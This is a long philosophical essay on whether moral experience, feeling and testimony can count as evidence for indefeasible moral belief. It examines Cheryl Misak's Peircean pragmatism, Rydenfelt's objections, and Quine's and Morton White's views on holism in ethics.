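# Moral experience, feeling and testimony as evidence for indefeasible moral belief

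## What would make a moral belief indefeasible?

Moral epistemology, a branch of philosophy, asks whether and how anyone can know that something is right or wrong. It also asks how much weight experience has as evidence, since people who change their minds about a moral matter often give an experience as the reason. Pragmatism, a tradition that began in the United States in the 1870s and explains ideas such as truth by the part they play in what people do, offers an answer. Its founder, Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), worked chiefly on logic and science. Cheryl Misak, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, has extended his account of truth to ethics, above all in *Truth, Politics, Morality* (2000). On her view, a true moral belief is an indefeasible one, meaning that no further experience or argument would overturn it, however far inquiry went.

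George Orwell's changes of mind about punishment illustrate how demanding a standard indefeasibility is. As a young man he served in the imperial police in Burma, a job that is hard to do without believing that the state may punish. He watched a man hanged, and in *The Road to Wigan Pier* (1937) he recalls that it seemed to him "worse than a thousand murders". His experience led him to give up that belief and hold instead that punishment always does more harm than the crime. By the time he wrote the book, he had reflected further and thought this new view sentimental nonsense, because someone has to protect peaceful people from violence. An indefeasible belief about punishment would be one that nothing, including the hanging and his later reasoning, would have given him good reason to drop.

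### Truth without an end of inquiry

Peirce's best-known formula, in the wording of *Comments on Diana B. Heney*, is that truth means "the opinion that would be agreed to by all who investigate". This is troublesome as a definition because investigators might all agree only because a government had frightened dissenters into silence, or they might die out before they reached the question. In an interview with Richard Marshall, Misak describes a true belief as the best one human beings could come to. It would account for the reasons and evidence if people inquired as far as they fruitfully could, and further inquiry could not improve on it. Her version requires neither universal agreement nor an end point to inquiry. *Truth, Pragmatism, and Democracy*, a critical paper on her political argument, explains that she offers this as an elucidation of truth and not a definition, because she is describing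 how people use the concept when they assert, doubt and inquire.

The word "would" is important here. Peirce once suggested that it means nothing to call a diamond hard if it lies at the bottom of the ocean and nobody will ever test it. He later corrected himself, saying that to call the diamond hard is to hold that it would resist if someone scratched it. The same reasoning resolves the problem of what he called buried secrets, questions whose evidence is permanently lost. Misak's example is a distant body in space that has burned up. Nobody can now check whether it was made of green cheese, but the question still has an answer, and we have good reason to think the answer is no. A moral example would be a killing that left no witness or record.

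Marshall makes the familiar complaint that Misak's account of truth confuses what is so with what people could find out. Surely, he objects, the composition of the moon depends on the moon. Misak agrees that it depends on the facts. She calls it an open question whether pragmatists confuse the two matters or rightly hold that nobody can separate them, and she favours the second answer because people can get at objects only through the ways they perceive and conceive of them. She also claims that her account has an advantage in ethics. If truth were a correspondence between words and mind-independent objects, she argues, there could be no truth in morals, whereas her account leaves the possibility open. This argument is somewhat hasty, because some moral realists do think that moral beliefs correspond to mind-independent facts, and a theory of truth does not become more credible merely by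 leaving room for ethics. Her account does, however, provide a question to ask about any moral belief, namely what would count against it.

### Certainty and stubbornness

A belief is indefeasible if no evidence would ever overturn it, including evidence the believer may never encounter. Certainty is a state of the believer, so someone can be certain of a belief that later experience will overturn, or hesitant about one that is indefeasible. Peirce, a fallibilist, thought that any belief, even a report of experience, may turn out to be wrong. Misak reconciles this with ordinary confidence through Peirce's distinction between absolute certainty, which nobody can have, and practical certainty, which we do have about whatever we cannot doubt "in our hearts and actions".

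The philosopher Diana Heney does not treat the wrongness of genocide, for example, as an open question, as Sabeen Ahmed notes in *Experience, Moral Truths, and Principled Pragmatism*, a Syndicate symposium on Heney's work. A fallibilist can fully live and legislate by that belief without claiming to have proved that nothing could ever count against it. Replying to Ahmed, Heney likewise warns against conflating the quest for truth with the quest for certainty.

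Stubbornness is easy to mistake for indefeasibility, at least from outside. A man who would go on approving of hangings whatever he saw or heard is using the method Peirce called tenacity. His opinion survives because he lets nothing count against it, and for Misak that means it is not a genuine belief. A genuine belief, she says, "resigns" in the face of good reason and evidence, and she follows Peirce in denying that anything settled by a method "extraneous to the facts" is a belief at all. Believing something because it is comforting is no better. When William James, Peirce's friend and fellow pragmatist, defended religious belief partly by what it does for the believer's life, Peirce replied that this amounted to saying that he could not believe a thing because he would be wretched if he did. Surviving an objection counts in a belief's favor only if the objection had some chance of overturning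 it.

### What an assertion commits a person to

Misak argues from what people do when they assert something that beliefs must answer to something. Someone who says that it was wrong to hang the man in Burma is committed to saying that the next hanging like it was wrong too. Since a belief is for Peirce partly a disposition to behave, a speaker who volunteers to pull the lever the following week gives others cause to doubt that he believes what he said. Asserting something also, in Misak's words, "commits one to engage, if called upon, in the enterprise of justification", and the speaker must be prepared to argue that other people would be warranted in believing it too. Anyone who exchanges reasons has to be ready to lose the argument, so the speaker is also committed to revising the claim if the reasons and the evidence go against it.

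On this account, a true belief is one that would withstand every challenge, so anyone who cares whether a belief is true has reason to look for whatever might defeat it. One person's life supplies few such challenges, so the believer must take seriously the experience of others, who may have encountered things he has not. Misak counts much more than sensory perception as experience. A supporter of hanging who has never considered what prison staff or the families of condemned men might tell him has failed to meet a standard he accepted when he claimed to be right.

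Critics dispute how much Misak's argument establishes. She wants it to justify democracy, and *Truth, Pragmatism, and Democracy* offers a counterexample in King Philo of Peirceton, an invented monarch who deliberates with all his subjects, gives them his reasons, changes his mind when their arguments are good enough, and never lets them vote. Philo honours every commitment that Misak thinks belief involves. The example seems right, and it helps to show that her argument supports only a claim to be heard.

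The same paper also questions Misak's starting point, that belief by its nature aims at truth. Perhaps belief aims at the believer's survival, and human beings evolved accordingly. The paper proposes the weaker premise that anyone who wants to accomplish something does well to seek advice, and so has reason to take other people's experience seriously. This still gives people a reason to listen to others, but it drops the connection to truth that Misak needs, because a belief can serve its holder's ends very well and be false. The tenacious man can also avoid her argument by conceding that his opinion is not a "belief" in her sense, and keeping it. Her argument has no force against someone who makes no claim to be right, though it does apply to the much more common person who says that hanging is just and expects others to accept it.

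### Does moral talk aim at truth?

All of this presumes that people who make moral statements are asserting something, and Misak's evidence for this is how they behave. They argue about right and wrong, and they think they should persuade others with reasons rather than browbeat them. They distinguish between thinking that they are right and being right. They draw conclusions from moral claims and, as Orwell did, regard views they have given up as mistakes. Few people treat a simple preference this way, and *Comments on Diana B. Heney* gives the example of pineapple ice cream. Misak told Marshall that by disagreeing and inquiring at all, people show that they take themselves to be aiming at the truth.

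They may still miss the truth, as she admits. In the interview she claims that there is truth to be had, and that "perhaps" it is to be had in morals as well as in science. The caution comes from Peirce. He agreed with Kant that inquirers have to assume that their question has an answer, but he denied that needing an assumption helps to prove it. He remarked that he had written cheques for $500 and so needed to assume that he had $500 in the bank, but had never found that the assumption affected his balance. J. L. Mackie, the best-known error theorist in ethics, accepted that moral talk aims at truth but held that it never reaches it, and the way people argue does not rule out his view.

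Non-cognitivists reject the picture at an earlier point, because they think someone who calls a hanging wrong is expressing an attitude, such as disapproval, or a commitment about how to act, rather than describing anything. The view is attractive because it explains why moral conviction moves people, as attitudes do, and needs neither moral facts nor a faculty for detecting them. It also leaves room for argument, since two people whose attitudes clash have something to settle and one of them may have the non-moral facts wrong. Cognitivists hold "that moral statements express beliefs and are truth-apt", meaning capable of being true or false. This definition is Heney's, quoted in Mark Porrovecchio's review *Toward a Pragmatist Metaethics* (2018), which shares its title with her book.

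Heney's book (2016) continues Misak's defence of cognitivism. According to Syndicate's summary, she argues that cognitivism fits what moral judgement is like from the inside, that it fits the norm of truth governing assertions generally, and that only a cognitivist can make sense of inferences from moral claims. *Toward a Pragmatist Metaethics*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, traces the last argument to Cian Dorr. Suppose someone accepts that if lying is wrong, God will punish liars. She then comes to think that lying is wrong, and concludes that God will punish liars. Her reasoning looks sound, but if "lying is wrong" expresses only an attitude, a change in her attitudes has produced a belief about what will happen, which is how wishful thinking works.

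Heney also contends that correction makes no sense under non-cognitivism, because people could criticise only when or how someone spoke. That overstates the case, since people can correct attitudes on the evidence. A woman who resents a colleague for a theft will drop the resentment when she learns that somebody else took the money. The inference argument is harder to answer.

The two camps differ less than their labels suggest. Heney places Huw Price among the expressivists, the modern heirs of non-cognitivism, and opposite Misak. But Misak counts Price and Simon Blackburn, a longtime defender of expressivism about ethics, among the philosophers she thinks agree with her view of truth. An expressivist can ask which attitudes would survive every improvement in information and argument, which is very nearly the question Misak asks.

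Porrovecchio reports that Heney defends the aspiration to truth that starts moral deliberation, without trying to prove any particular moral judgement true. On her account, inquirers have to assume that a moral question has a true answer and that some reality constrains it. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes her description of such assumptions as "working hypotheses that we hold steady for the purpose of inquiry itself". *Comments on Diana B. Heney* asks whether reflection on moral life, her main method, can be enough to support a theory of this kind. Such reflection is probably enough to establish the aspiration, but it cannot show which moral beliefs fulfil it.

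### Why the evidence can only be indirect

Whether a moral belief is indefeasible depends on what would happen over the whole course of an inquiry that nobody will complete, so nobody can observe that it is. A diamond's hardness also depends on what would happen if it were scratched, but one scratch test is good evidence of it, because diamonds are much alike and so are scratches. People's moral experiences can be quite different, so a belief that has withstood one person's experience may not withstand another's.

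Majority opinion does not make up for the missing observation. Ahmed imagines a woman who feels a visceral repulsion at capital punishment and therefore judges that even the execution of Adolf Eichmann, the Nazi official whom an Israeli court convicted of crimes against humanity, was unjust. If the majority settles the matter, she is wrong simply because she is outnumbered, and so was every reformer at first. Heney thinks of truth as "group work", but she grants in her reply that some communities are not epistemically reliable. The woman's repulsion may therefore count as evidence against the belief that the execution was just, whatever her neighbours think, though perhaps she should revise the repulsion or some other belief instead. If people who have felt what she feels and listened to her reasons still believe that the execution was just, that suggests, but does not prove, that their belief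 would hold up under further inquiry.

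## What counts as experience, and is the notion too broad?

If experience means only what we perceive through the five senses, the repulsion of the woman who recoils at Eichmann's execution is a fact about her and not evidence about the execution, since she cannot see or hear injustice. The same is true of whatever Orwell felt at the hanging in Burma. Misak thinks that anyone who starts from this definition has decided against ethics before examining it. She therefore looks for a description of experience that does not mention the senses, and leaves open whether anything in moral life fits it.

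### Experience as what forces itself on us

Misak (2008), in *Experience, Narrative, and Ethical Deliberation*, considers two accounts of what counts as experience. One comes from the American philosopher W. V. Quine, who identified observation sentences by how people behave. A sentence qualifies if witnesses to the same scene will agree on the spot about whether to assent to it. Some moral sentences could pass this test, such as Misak's example of "that's odious", said by someone who sees the sexual assault of a child. Quine was not keen on applying his idea to ethics. Another drawback for a moral inquirer is that the test makes observation depend on agreement, so the first person to be appalled by a practice that everyone around him accepts would not count as observing anything.

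Misak prefers Peirce's definition, which classes as perception anything in which "a positive qualitative content is forced upon one's acknowledgement" without offering a reason for itself. The person learns this content and cannot ignore it. Peirce's example was a yellow chair with a green cushion, across the table from where he sat writing. He could not dismiss the chair as he would a daydream, and it came with no argument for believing in it. He also allowed for a wider class of things that resemble perception because they force themselves on us in a similar way.

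Peirce developed this definition in an essay on telepathy, where he asked whether people who reported visions of distant events might be perceiving something. He thought telepathy was far from established and expected most such visions to be illusory. But he wanted a notion of perception broad enough that he could examine them alongside ordinary sight, and he accepted that it would include dreams and hallucinations. On his view, calling something an experience does not settle whether things are as they appear in it.

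The definition covers very different events. A chemist dips blue litmus paper into a liquid she takes for water, and the paper turns red. A mathematician working through the proof of a theorem he doubted reaches a line where he can no longer see how the conclusion could fail. A teacher sees older boys making a younger one beg for his shoes, and it strikes her as cruel before she has thought about cruelty. The mathematician may have done the whole proof in his head, and cruelty is not a colour or a sound. But none of these people chose the result, and each would have to make an effort to disregard it. The definition excludes the chemist's hope that the liquid is water, because hoping that it is water does not make it appear to her as water. It also excludes a resolution by the teacher to think well of the boys, because the resolution is her own doing.

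Peirce's notion of experience was already broad before Misak applied it to ethics. According to *What Do We Perceive?*, a paper on his theory of perception, he held that people can perceive habits, law-like properties, possibilities and the relation between a sign and what it stands for. The paper does not present this list as complete, but it does not mention moral qualities. Misak therefore has a precedent for including more than colours and sounds, but she still has to argue that people can perceive cruelty.

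### From impact to judgement to scrutiny

The scene first makes an impact on the teacher, which Peirce calls a percept in the case of sight. This impact is neither true nor false, because it is not yet a statement. Then she finds herself judging that the boys are being cruel. In *Perceptual Judgments and Generality*, from his Harvard lectures, Peirce (1903) describes a perceptual judgement as one "absolutely forced upon my acceptance" by a process that he cannot control and so cannot criticise. The teacher can criticise the judgement only once she has made it, for example by asking whether the boys are rehearsing a play.

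The judgement goes well beyond the impact. Someone who calls the chair yellow separates its colour from the rest of it and groups it with other yellow things, and the teacher's word "cruel" likewise groups this scene with others. Peirce illustrates the point in *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments* with a trick drawing, a wavy line that looks like a stone wall once the artist has finished it. "Wavy line" and "stone wall" are two ways of classifying the same marks, and we have a decided preference for one of them when we look. In an outline drawing of a flight of steps, we seem to see the steps from above for a while, and then suddenly from below. The classification is part of the judgement from the start, and the viewer did not consciously put it there.

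Misak concludes that people have no raw experiences against which to check their beliefs, only beliefs about what they experienced. She borrows the philosopher Dorothy Emmet's distinction between being "brute and stubborn" and being "bare and naked". The distinction helps answer a familiar objection, that the teacher sees cruelty only because of how her parents raised her. Her upbringing certainly affects what she sees, just as familiarity with stone walls affects what a viewer sees and training affects what a chemist notices in a test tube. If judgements shaped by earlier learning didn't count as experience, very little scientific observation would. Whether the teacher's upbringing made her better or worse at noticing cruelty is a good question for the stage of scrutiny.

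It may seem odd to give any authority to a judgement that might be wrong and that arrived without reasons. The logical empiricists, early twentieth-century philosophers who hoped to rest science on reports of sensation, wanted a judgement that could not be wrong. They found that "blue, here, now" is beyond error only if it describes how things seem to the speaker. But they wanted to know about the world, and a report of how things seem does not establish whether anything in the world is blue. The teacher faces the same choice, because "It seems cruel to me" is very safe to say but gives no information about the boys.

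Misak gives perceptual judgements a fallible authority instead, for two reasons. The first is that we cannot help paying attention to them, and inquiry has to start somewhere. Peirce argues for this in *Perceptual Judgments and Generality*. Suppose I judge that one event came after another. I may have inferred this from two other judgements, that the later event followed a third event and that the third followed the earlier one. But these are judgements of the same kind. If I had to infer every such judgement from others, I would have to complete an infinite series of separate inferences before I reached any conclusion. So some judgements must come to us without reasoning.

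The second reason is that perceptual judgements tend not to mislead us, and when they do we can usually explain why. Misak admits that we rely on more judgements of the same sort to check this, so that "we are indeed pulling ourselves up by our own bootstraps". She thinks everyone is in this position, including scientists.

Peirce describes an experience that shows how a judgement can have authority and still be false. He was sitting in a stationary railway carriage when another train went slowly past, and his own train seemed to be moving. He checked for jarring and the noise of wheels and found neither, but the impression remained. It gave way when he looked down at the other train's wheels and, after a few seconds, that train seemed to start up. In Misak's more social example of the same process, a person takes offence at the remark that she is not complex, and later sees that the speaker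 meant it as a compliment.

The appeal to a good record gives less support in ethics than in the case of sight. We can explain the illusion in the carriage because we know something about vision and motion, and scientists have a causal theory that connects what people see with what is there. Misak grants that ethics has no such theory, but replies that causal theories are our own work too and that the bootstrapping will just be "more prominent" in ethics. This somewhat understates the difference. Physicists can check a theory of light against many things besides what people report seeing, but we have to check a theory of when moral reactions mislead us largely against other moral reactions. The teacher's judgement still has some authority, because she cannot help attending to it, but she has less assurance that judgements like it are usually right.

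### Being struck and being persuaded

Misak recognises two forms of moral experience. One is the felt response, an unreasoned reaction to a case as good or bad, such as the teacher's reaction in the playground or Orwell's at the gallows. The other is the experience of being compelled to accept a moral conclusion by an argument, a story or an imagined case. A supporter of hanging might read an argument about wrongful convictions and find, against his will, that he no longer thinks the practice just. A philosopher might ask him to imagine a state that could deter ten murders by hanging someone it knows to be innocent. He means to defend deterrence but finds that he cannot accept this hanging. Misak says that our responses to such hypothetical cases can be data, just as accounts of real events can.

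Misak's own stay in intensive care gave her examples of both emotional and rational experience. She felt horror when she reflected that her doctors had let her take part in decisions while she was in no condition to think clearly. She also came to see that letting gravely ill patients take part in this way is dangerous, an experience she calls, "for want of a better word, rational". She doubts that anyone can always separate emotional, rational and moral responses. Her conclusion about patients surprised her, since at the time she had desperately wanted a say. Her surprise is some evidence that she did not produce the response to suit an opinion she already had.

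The second form does not fit Peirce's definition very well, because an argument consists of reasons, which a perception does not give us. When Misak quotes Peirce on the wider class of things that resemble perception, she stops at "exerts a force upon us", but his sentence goes on to restrict the class to what makes us acknowledge it "without any adequate reason". He also says that an axiom, unlike the chair, at least seems reasonable. On a strict reading, then, someone who accepts a conclusion because the argument for it is good has not had an experience.

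Peirce suggests a way around this when he discusses mathematical proof later in the same essay. At some point in any proof, the reader has to see that a line follows. He can cite a rule to justify the step, but then he has to see that the rule applies, and adding further rules only postpones this. Peirce says we know such things precisely as we know that what is before our eyes is yellow, by "a compulsion similar to that of the perceptual judgment". The premises are the reader's reasons for the conclusion, but he has no further reason for taking them to support it. He just finds that they do. In this sense, the supporter of hanging has an experience when he finds that the argument about wrongful convictions works. This brings both forms under one definition, but it also makes experience a part of all reasoning, and a critic could fairly ask what the word excludes.

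### Compulsion and coercion

Governments and gangs also try to force opinions on people. A man may say that hanging is a just punishment because the police will arrest him if he doesn't, but the threat affects only what he says, not what he thinks. The threat is an experience in Peirce's sense, because it forces itself on him, and it is evidence about the police. It is not evidence about hanging, because the police would apply the same pressure whether or not hanging was just. By contrast, litmus turning red is evidence that the liquid in the chemist's beaker is acid, because it would not turn red in water.

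Indoctrination is a more difficult case because it can change what people think. Suppose a family raises a boy to believe that the touch of someone from a lower caste pollutes him. As an adult he feels immediate, involuntary disgust at such a touch, and the other person seems unclean to him, though nobody is threatening him any longer. By Peirce's definition he is having an experience, and Misak cannot deny this without ceasing to define experience by its force. She has to accept the experience and then show that it misleads him, perhaps by asking whether his teachers could have produced the same disgust toward any group they picked. Her account therefore depends heavily on scrutinising experiences, and she needs a way to do so without assuming at the outset which ones are good.

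### Rydenfelt's dilemma

In *Democracy and Moral Inquiry*, Henrik Rydenfelt mainly criticizes Misak's argument for democracy, which rests on the claim that beliefs must respond to experience. He asks what "experience" means in this claim. It might mean only the kinds of thing that a liberal democrat accepts as evidence, such as what other people have suffered and the arguments they offer. In that case Misak's claim is a norm about what good evidence is, and the illiberal people she hopes to answer will reject it. Or "experience" might mean anything that a belief could respond to, a sense in which Rydenfelt calls it "an objectionable fudge-word". Nobody will reject the claim then, because it amounts to saying that beliefs respond to whatever they respond to.

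The dilemma rests on an idea of the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. He held that a sensation justifies a belief only if the observer also knows that sensations of that kind reliably indicate what the belief is about. Red litmus paper is no evidence of acid to someone who thinks the paper changes colour at random. Rydenfelt applies this to all experience. However forceful an experience is, it counts for or against a person's belief only if that person accepts a standard by which it counts, and people accept different standards.

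Rydenfelt's first example is the tenacious man, whose opinion Misak does not count as a genuine belief. He points out that Peirce did not say this in "The Fixation of Belief", the 1877 essay from which she takes the idea. In that essay Peirce treats tenacity as one way of settling belief and admires its "strength, simplicity, and directness". The believer begins to doubt the method only when other people's disagreement starts to matter to him. Peirce even calls it "an egotistical impertinence" to object that such a man is irrational, since the objection only means that his method is not ours.

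Rydenfelt seems to be right about the essay, but the example does little to undermine the definition of experience. The tenacious man's resolve to keep his opinion is his own doing, so it does not count as an experience. The horror he feels at a hanging does count, even though he does not let it change anything. The disagreement about him is over what to call a belief.

A follower of authority responds to something outside himself. If his church reversed its teaching on capital punishment, he would change his mind the next day, and neither the suffering of prisoners nor the arguments of critics would have influenced him. Misak cannot answer that a church's word is no substitute for experience, because her own method relies on taking other people's word for what they have been through. She can ask why he trusts the church. If he trusts it because he thinks it has usually been right, he allows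 that it could be wrong and that somebody might find this out. If he would trust it whatever anyone found out, he is treating its opinion as the tenacious man treats his own. Many believers are somewhere in between, because they once had reasons for their trust but would be slow to re-examine them.

Revelation is the most awkward example because it fits Peirce's definition so well. A man praying about the death penalty may be overcome by the conviction that God commands it. He doesn't choose the conviction, it has a definite content, and no argument comes with it. If this counts as an experience, he can respond fully to experience without ever listening to a prisoner.

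### Can scrutiny deal with revelation?

Misak anticipated some of this in *Truth, Politics, Morality*. Following Wittgenstein, she first suggests that religious people may have faith rather than beliefs, and that anyone who asks them for evidence has misunderstood them. Rydenfelt objects, fairly, that it is artificial to deny that religious people have beliefs merely because they do not respond to the evidence Misak thinks they should. In her second, more promising suggestion, Misak accepts that a theist has a genuine belief if he offers as his reason a revelation, or a sacred book he takes to be keyed to the evidence, and is ready to revise his view if he meets stronger reasons. Rydenfelt regards this as a damaging admission, because the only stronger reason such a theist would recognise is more evidence of the same kind, such as another revelation.

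However, by allowing that a later revelation could correct an earlier one, the theist has also admitted that a revelation can mislead, so he needs some way to tell which ones do. He cannot go by their force, since both were forceful. He might ask whether a revelation agrees with his other revelations, with what he believes about God, or with what other devout people report. In each case he is comparing one experience with others. This does not yet oblige him to consult prisoners. But members of another sect may have had visions in which God forbids the death penalty, and he has to explain why these should not count when they have everything that recommends his own.

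Misak's other reply is that we may discount a compulsion that fits with nothing else, as we discount a hallucination. Peirce held that a hallucination differs from a real perception only in how it relates to other perceptions. Someone who hallucinates a chair and expects a visitor to see it, for example, will probably be disappointed. Misak makes a similar demand of moral experience, drawing on the British philosopher David Wiggins. He argues that if something is so, either it can strike other people as it struck me, or I should be able to explain why it is inaccessible to them. Misak also requires that others could have the experience themselves, or at least that the person can communicate it to them. A revelation that its recipient declares to be beyond words would not qualify.

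These replies answer the charge that Misak's notion of experience is empty. For her, an experience must have content that bears on the question, come unchosen, and then survive comparison with other experiences. Many things that influence opinion fail one of these conditions. Bribes, vanity and tiredness, for example, can all affect what a man believes about hanging, but none of them presents hanging to him as just or unjust.

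The charge that Misak relies on a contested norm is harder to answer. Her comparison with hallucination works against a solitary visionary, but less well against a religious community whose members have had similar revelations for centuries, interpret them by the same scripture, and explain that sin prevents outsiders from sharing them. Their experiences fit together very well, so Misak can call them mistaken only if she insists that these experiences should also fit those of outsiders, which is the norm the community rejects. A mystic also doesn't have to agree that being unable to put an experience into words makes it worthless as evidence.

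Misak could respond that because the community claims to have found the truth for everyone, it owes an explanation to people whose experience differs. Rydenfelt accepts that moral opinions aspire to a truth that all believers share, but he denies that this commits people to sharing a notion of evidence. The community also already has an explanation, which is that the objectors' experience is distorted by sin. Misak can still ask whether anything would count against that explanation. If members attribute every objector's experience to sin simply because he objects, the same explanation would protect the opposite doctrine equally well. Members could find this troubling without being liberals, but only if they care whether their way of answering objections would work just as well for a false doctrine.

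Science has no complete answer to the charge either. Rydenfelt himself says that there is no non-circular argument for the scientific method, and that choosing a method means taking a position on a substantial normative question. A chemist cannot prove to a determined follower of authority that litmus paper is a better guide to acidity than a sacred text. We still count litmus paper as evidence of acidity, while accepting that its value as evidence depends on a norm that some people reject, and Misak can say the same about moral experience.

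Misak does have to give up the idea that the duty to listen to others follows from the nature of belief alone. At times she claims only that people who want beliefs that will withstand experience should listen to others, and that virtually everybody says they want such beliefs. Rydenfelt objects that even if everyone has this aim, it does not follow that they ought to have it, a point Misak herself made against the political philosopher John Rawls. Rydenfelt is right, but the more modest claim applies only to people who have the aim.

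Rydenfelt's appeal to Sellars leaves a further difficulty that does not depend on religion. A prison officer might be trained to regard pity for a condemned man as a weakness, to be mastered like a fear of heights. At an execution he feels pity as strongly as anyone could. He admits that it forced itself on him and that other people feel it too, but by the standard he was taught, it is only a sign of bad nerves. Orwell, at the time, took what he felt as a reason to think punishment wrong. Both reactions are experiences by Peirce's definition, but we cannot use it to decide which man understood his own correctly. The passenger in the stationary carriage has also learned to disregard a strong impression, but he can check it by looking at the wheels of the other train, and it is much less clear what the officer could check his pity against.

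## Can experience clash with a moral belief as it can with a scientific one?

Orwell and the prison officer felt much the same thing at a hanging but disagreed about which of their beliefs it counted against. Scientists face a similar choice when an experiment does not turn out as predicted. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed this out for physics in 1906, and in the 1950s Quine extended the point to all our beliefs about the world, even logic and mathematics. Their view, a form of holism, is that beliefs are tested against experience in groups, so a clash does not show which one to give up. Misak uses holism to argue that experience can overturn moral beliefs too, although Quine left ethics out.

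### The Quine-Duhem thesis

A scientific hypothesis hardly ever implies anything observable by itself. It does so only together with auxiliary assumptions about the instruments, the circumstances and the rest of the theory. If H is the hypothesis, A1 to An are the auxiliary assumptions, and O is what they lead us to observe, the reasoning goes like this:

1. If H and A1 to An are all true, we will observe O.
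2. We do not observe O.
3. So at least one of H and A1 to An is false.

We can deduce nothing beyond the third line. The failed observation shows that the conjunction is false, but not whether H is the false part.

In the early nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was straying from the path predicted by Newton's law of gravitation. Urbain Le Verrier kept the law and gave up the assumption that no unknown body was pulling on the planet. He calculated where such a body must be, and in 1846 Johann Galle pointed a telescope there and found Neptune. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the prediction, so Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan. Nobody could find it, and in 1915 Einstein explained the discrepancy with a new theory of gravity. The two clashes had the same logical form, but further observation supported Newton's law only in the case of Uranus.

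Orwell's experience in Burma fits the same form. Suppose H is the belief that the state may rightly hang criminals. The auxiliary assumptions are that the court convicted the right man and that a rightful punishment will not strike a sane witness as monstrous. With H, these lead Orwell to expect that the hanging will be grim but not monstrous, yet it strikes him as monstrous. He could give up H, as he did at first, or suspect that the man was innocent. He could also give up the second assumption, which is roughly what he did later when he decided he had been sentimental.

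Without this connecting assumption, the belief that hanging is right implies nothing about what anyone will feel. Chemists similarly assume that red paper looks red to people with normal sight in good light, but they know much more about when their assumption holds.

### Quine's case against ethics

Quine (1978), in *On the Nature of Moral Values*, regrets what he calls the "methodological infirmity" of ethics as compared with science. He grants that both have some contact with observation, since scientific theories predict observable events and moral codes apply to observable acts. But whether a predicted event happens does not depend on the theory, whereas "we can judge the morality of an act only by our moral standards themselves". Galle might have pointed his telescope where Neptune was predicted to be and found nothing. A man who judges a hanging by the principle that murderers deserve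 to die will find it just, and it is hard to see what he could observe at the prison that would change his mind. Quine concluded that science "retains some title to a correspondence theory of truth" and that ethics does not. Folke Tersman (1998), in *Quine on Ethics*, reads this as a fairly conventional form of non-cognitivism.

Quine gave a more detailed argument in 1986, in a reply to his former Harvard colleague Morton White. *Morton White's Moral Pragmatism* (Sinclair, 2011) reconstructs the exchange. Quine holds that testing a belief requires observation sentences, which witnesses accept or reject on the spot. He considers "That's outrageous", said when someone beats a cripple or steals a wreath, and supposes that every witness would agree at once. The sentence still does not qualify, because people also apply it to many acts that they judge using information not every witness has. A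 visitor who sees a man take money from an old woman's kitchen table will be outraged, but a neighbour who knows that he is her son and pays her bills will not. Agreement on "That's a rabbit" rarely depends on such information. Quine thinks the difference arises because the sight of a rabbit reliably produces the same sensation in everyone, whereas people share an emotion about an act only if they also share beliefs about it.

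In *Quinean ethics* (1982), the American philosopher Owen Flanagan replies to Quine that Quine's own naturalism supports a cognitivist view of ethics. He also argues that people act on their moral codes, and that the results can give them a way to judge their standards where they would otherwise have none. For example, a community that beats its children to make them considerate may find that the beatings make them sly. This is a real test, and it does not require experience to test rules one at a time, since the community can blame its beliefs about children instead of the rule. However, it tests the belief that beating makes children considerate. If the beatings did have that effect, the community would still need some other reason to think them wrong.

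In a 1988 article, Flanagan also objects to Quine's example. He argues that people agree less about what is outrageous than about what is cruel, so "It is cruel of that man to torture that cripple" would be a better candidate. Jay Campbell, who defends a non-cognitivist reading of Quine, answers that this sentence combines "That man is torturing that cripple" with "That's cruel", and that only the first part is observational. Sinclair thinks this reply cannot settle the matter, because Quine later accepted that all observation sentences depend somewhat on background beliefs. His test is whether a child could take significant steps toward learning a sentence just by responding to the right situations, and by this test he thinks "That's bad" is on a par with "It's raining".

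Sinclair is probably right that children learn to say "That's bad" in much the same way, but this doesn't remove Quine's worry. A child who has learned from her parents to say "It's raining" can later correct them by putting her hand out of the window, but if they have taught her that it is bad for a low-caste neighbour to touch their food, she can't correct them by looking more closely at the neighbour's hand. Alican (2021) defends the charge of methodological infirmity at book length in *Quine on Ethics*, against Flanagan and White among others.

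Quine's contrast is too strong, though, because people do more than apply the moral standards they already hold. The hanging was justified by Orwell's standards at the time, but it still appalled him. His upbringing may well have influenced his reaction, but the reaction did not come from the belief about punishment that it clashed with. A test of a belief needs to be independent only of that belief, not of everything else the person thinks.

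### White's argument about abortion

White thought that Quine should have extended his holism to ethics, and he worked out how in *What Is and What Ought to Be Done* (1981). He called the view "corporatism", according to a review by Lawrence Becker listed on PhilPeople. Its later name is holistic pragmatism, which Pihlström, in *Morton White’s Philosophy of Culture*, describes as the view that descriptive and normative statements form a "seamless web" that we must test as a whole. White's example concerns a woman who has ended her pregnancy:

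1. It is always wrong to take a human being's life.
2. This mother ended the life of the fetus she was carrying.
3. Every living fetus in a woman's womb is a human being.
4. So the mother took a human being's life.
5. So she did something wrong.

The mother feels she has done nothing wrong. White calls this her feeling of moral obligation, and he thinks it can justify her in denying the conclusion. But the conclusion follows from the premises, so she has to give up something else too.

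She could reject the principle that taking a human life is always wrong, perhaps replacing it with one that makes exceptions. She could deny that she took the life of a fetus, for instance because it had already died. She could deny that a fetus is a human being. She could even give up the logical law that leads from the premises to the conclusion, since Quine allows scientists this option in principle. She can deny line 4 only by giving up line 2, line 3 or the logic, so it is not a separate option. White also allows that she might keep all the premises and discount her feeling. He borrows an argument from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who held that we may have to withdraw even "This looks red" if it conflicts with enough of what we believe.

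White compares a person whose moral feeling clashes with her beliefs to a scientist who expects litmus paper to look red and sees green. The scientist can revise the beliefs behind his prediction, the logic he used, or his report of how the paper looked. Unusually, White allows a moral feeling to overturn a descriptive belief, and he defends a right to "alter one's description of an act in response to one's moral assessment". This sounds like wishful thinking, the fault Dorr finds in the non-cognitivist's account of inference.

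Whether it is wishful thinking depends on which premise the mother gives up. If she concluded from her clear conscience that the fetus had already died, she would be deceiving herself, because her conscience is no guide to medical facts. The premise that every fetus is a human being is different, because doctors could tell her everything about a fetus's heart and nerves without settling whether it belongs with the beings whose lives the principle protects. If "human being" includes this moral status, a moral response can be a reason to revise the premise. If the term is purely biological, she should probably revise the principle instead. White's example is therefore most convincing if the premise he treats as descriptive is partly moral.

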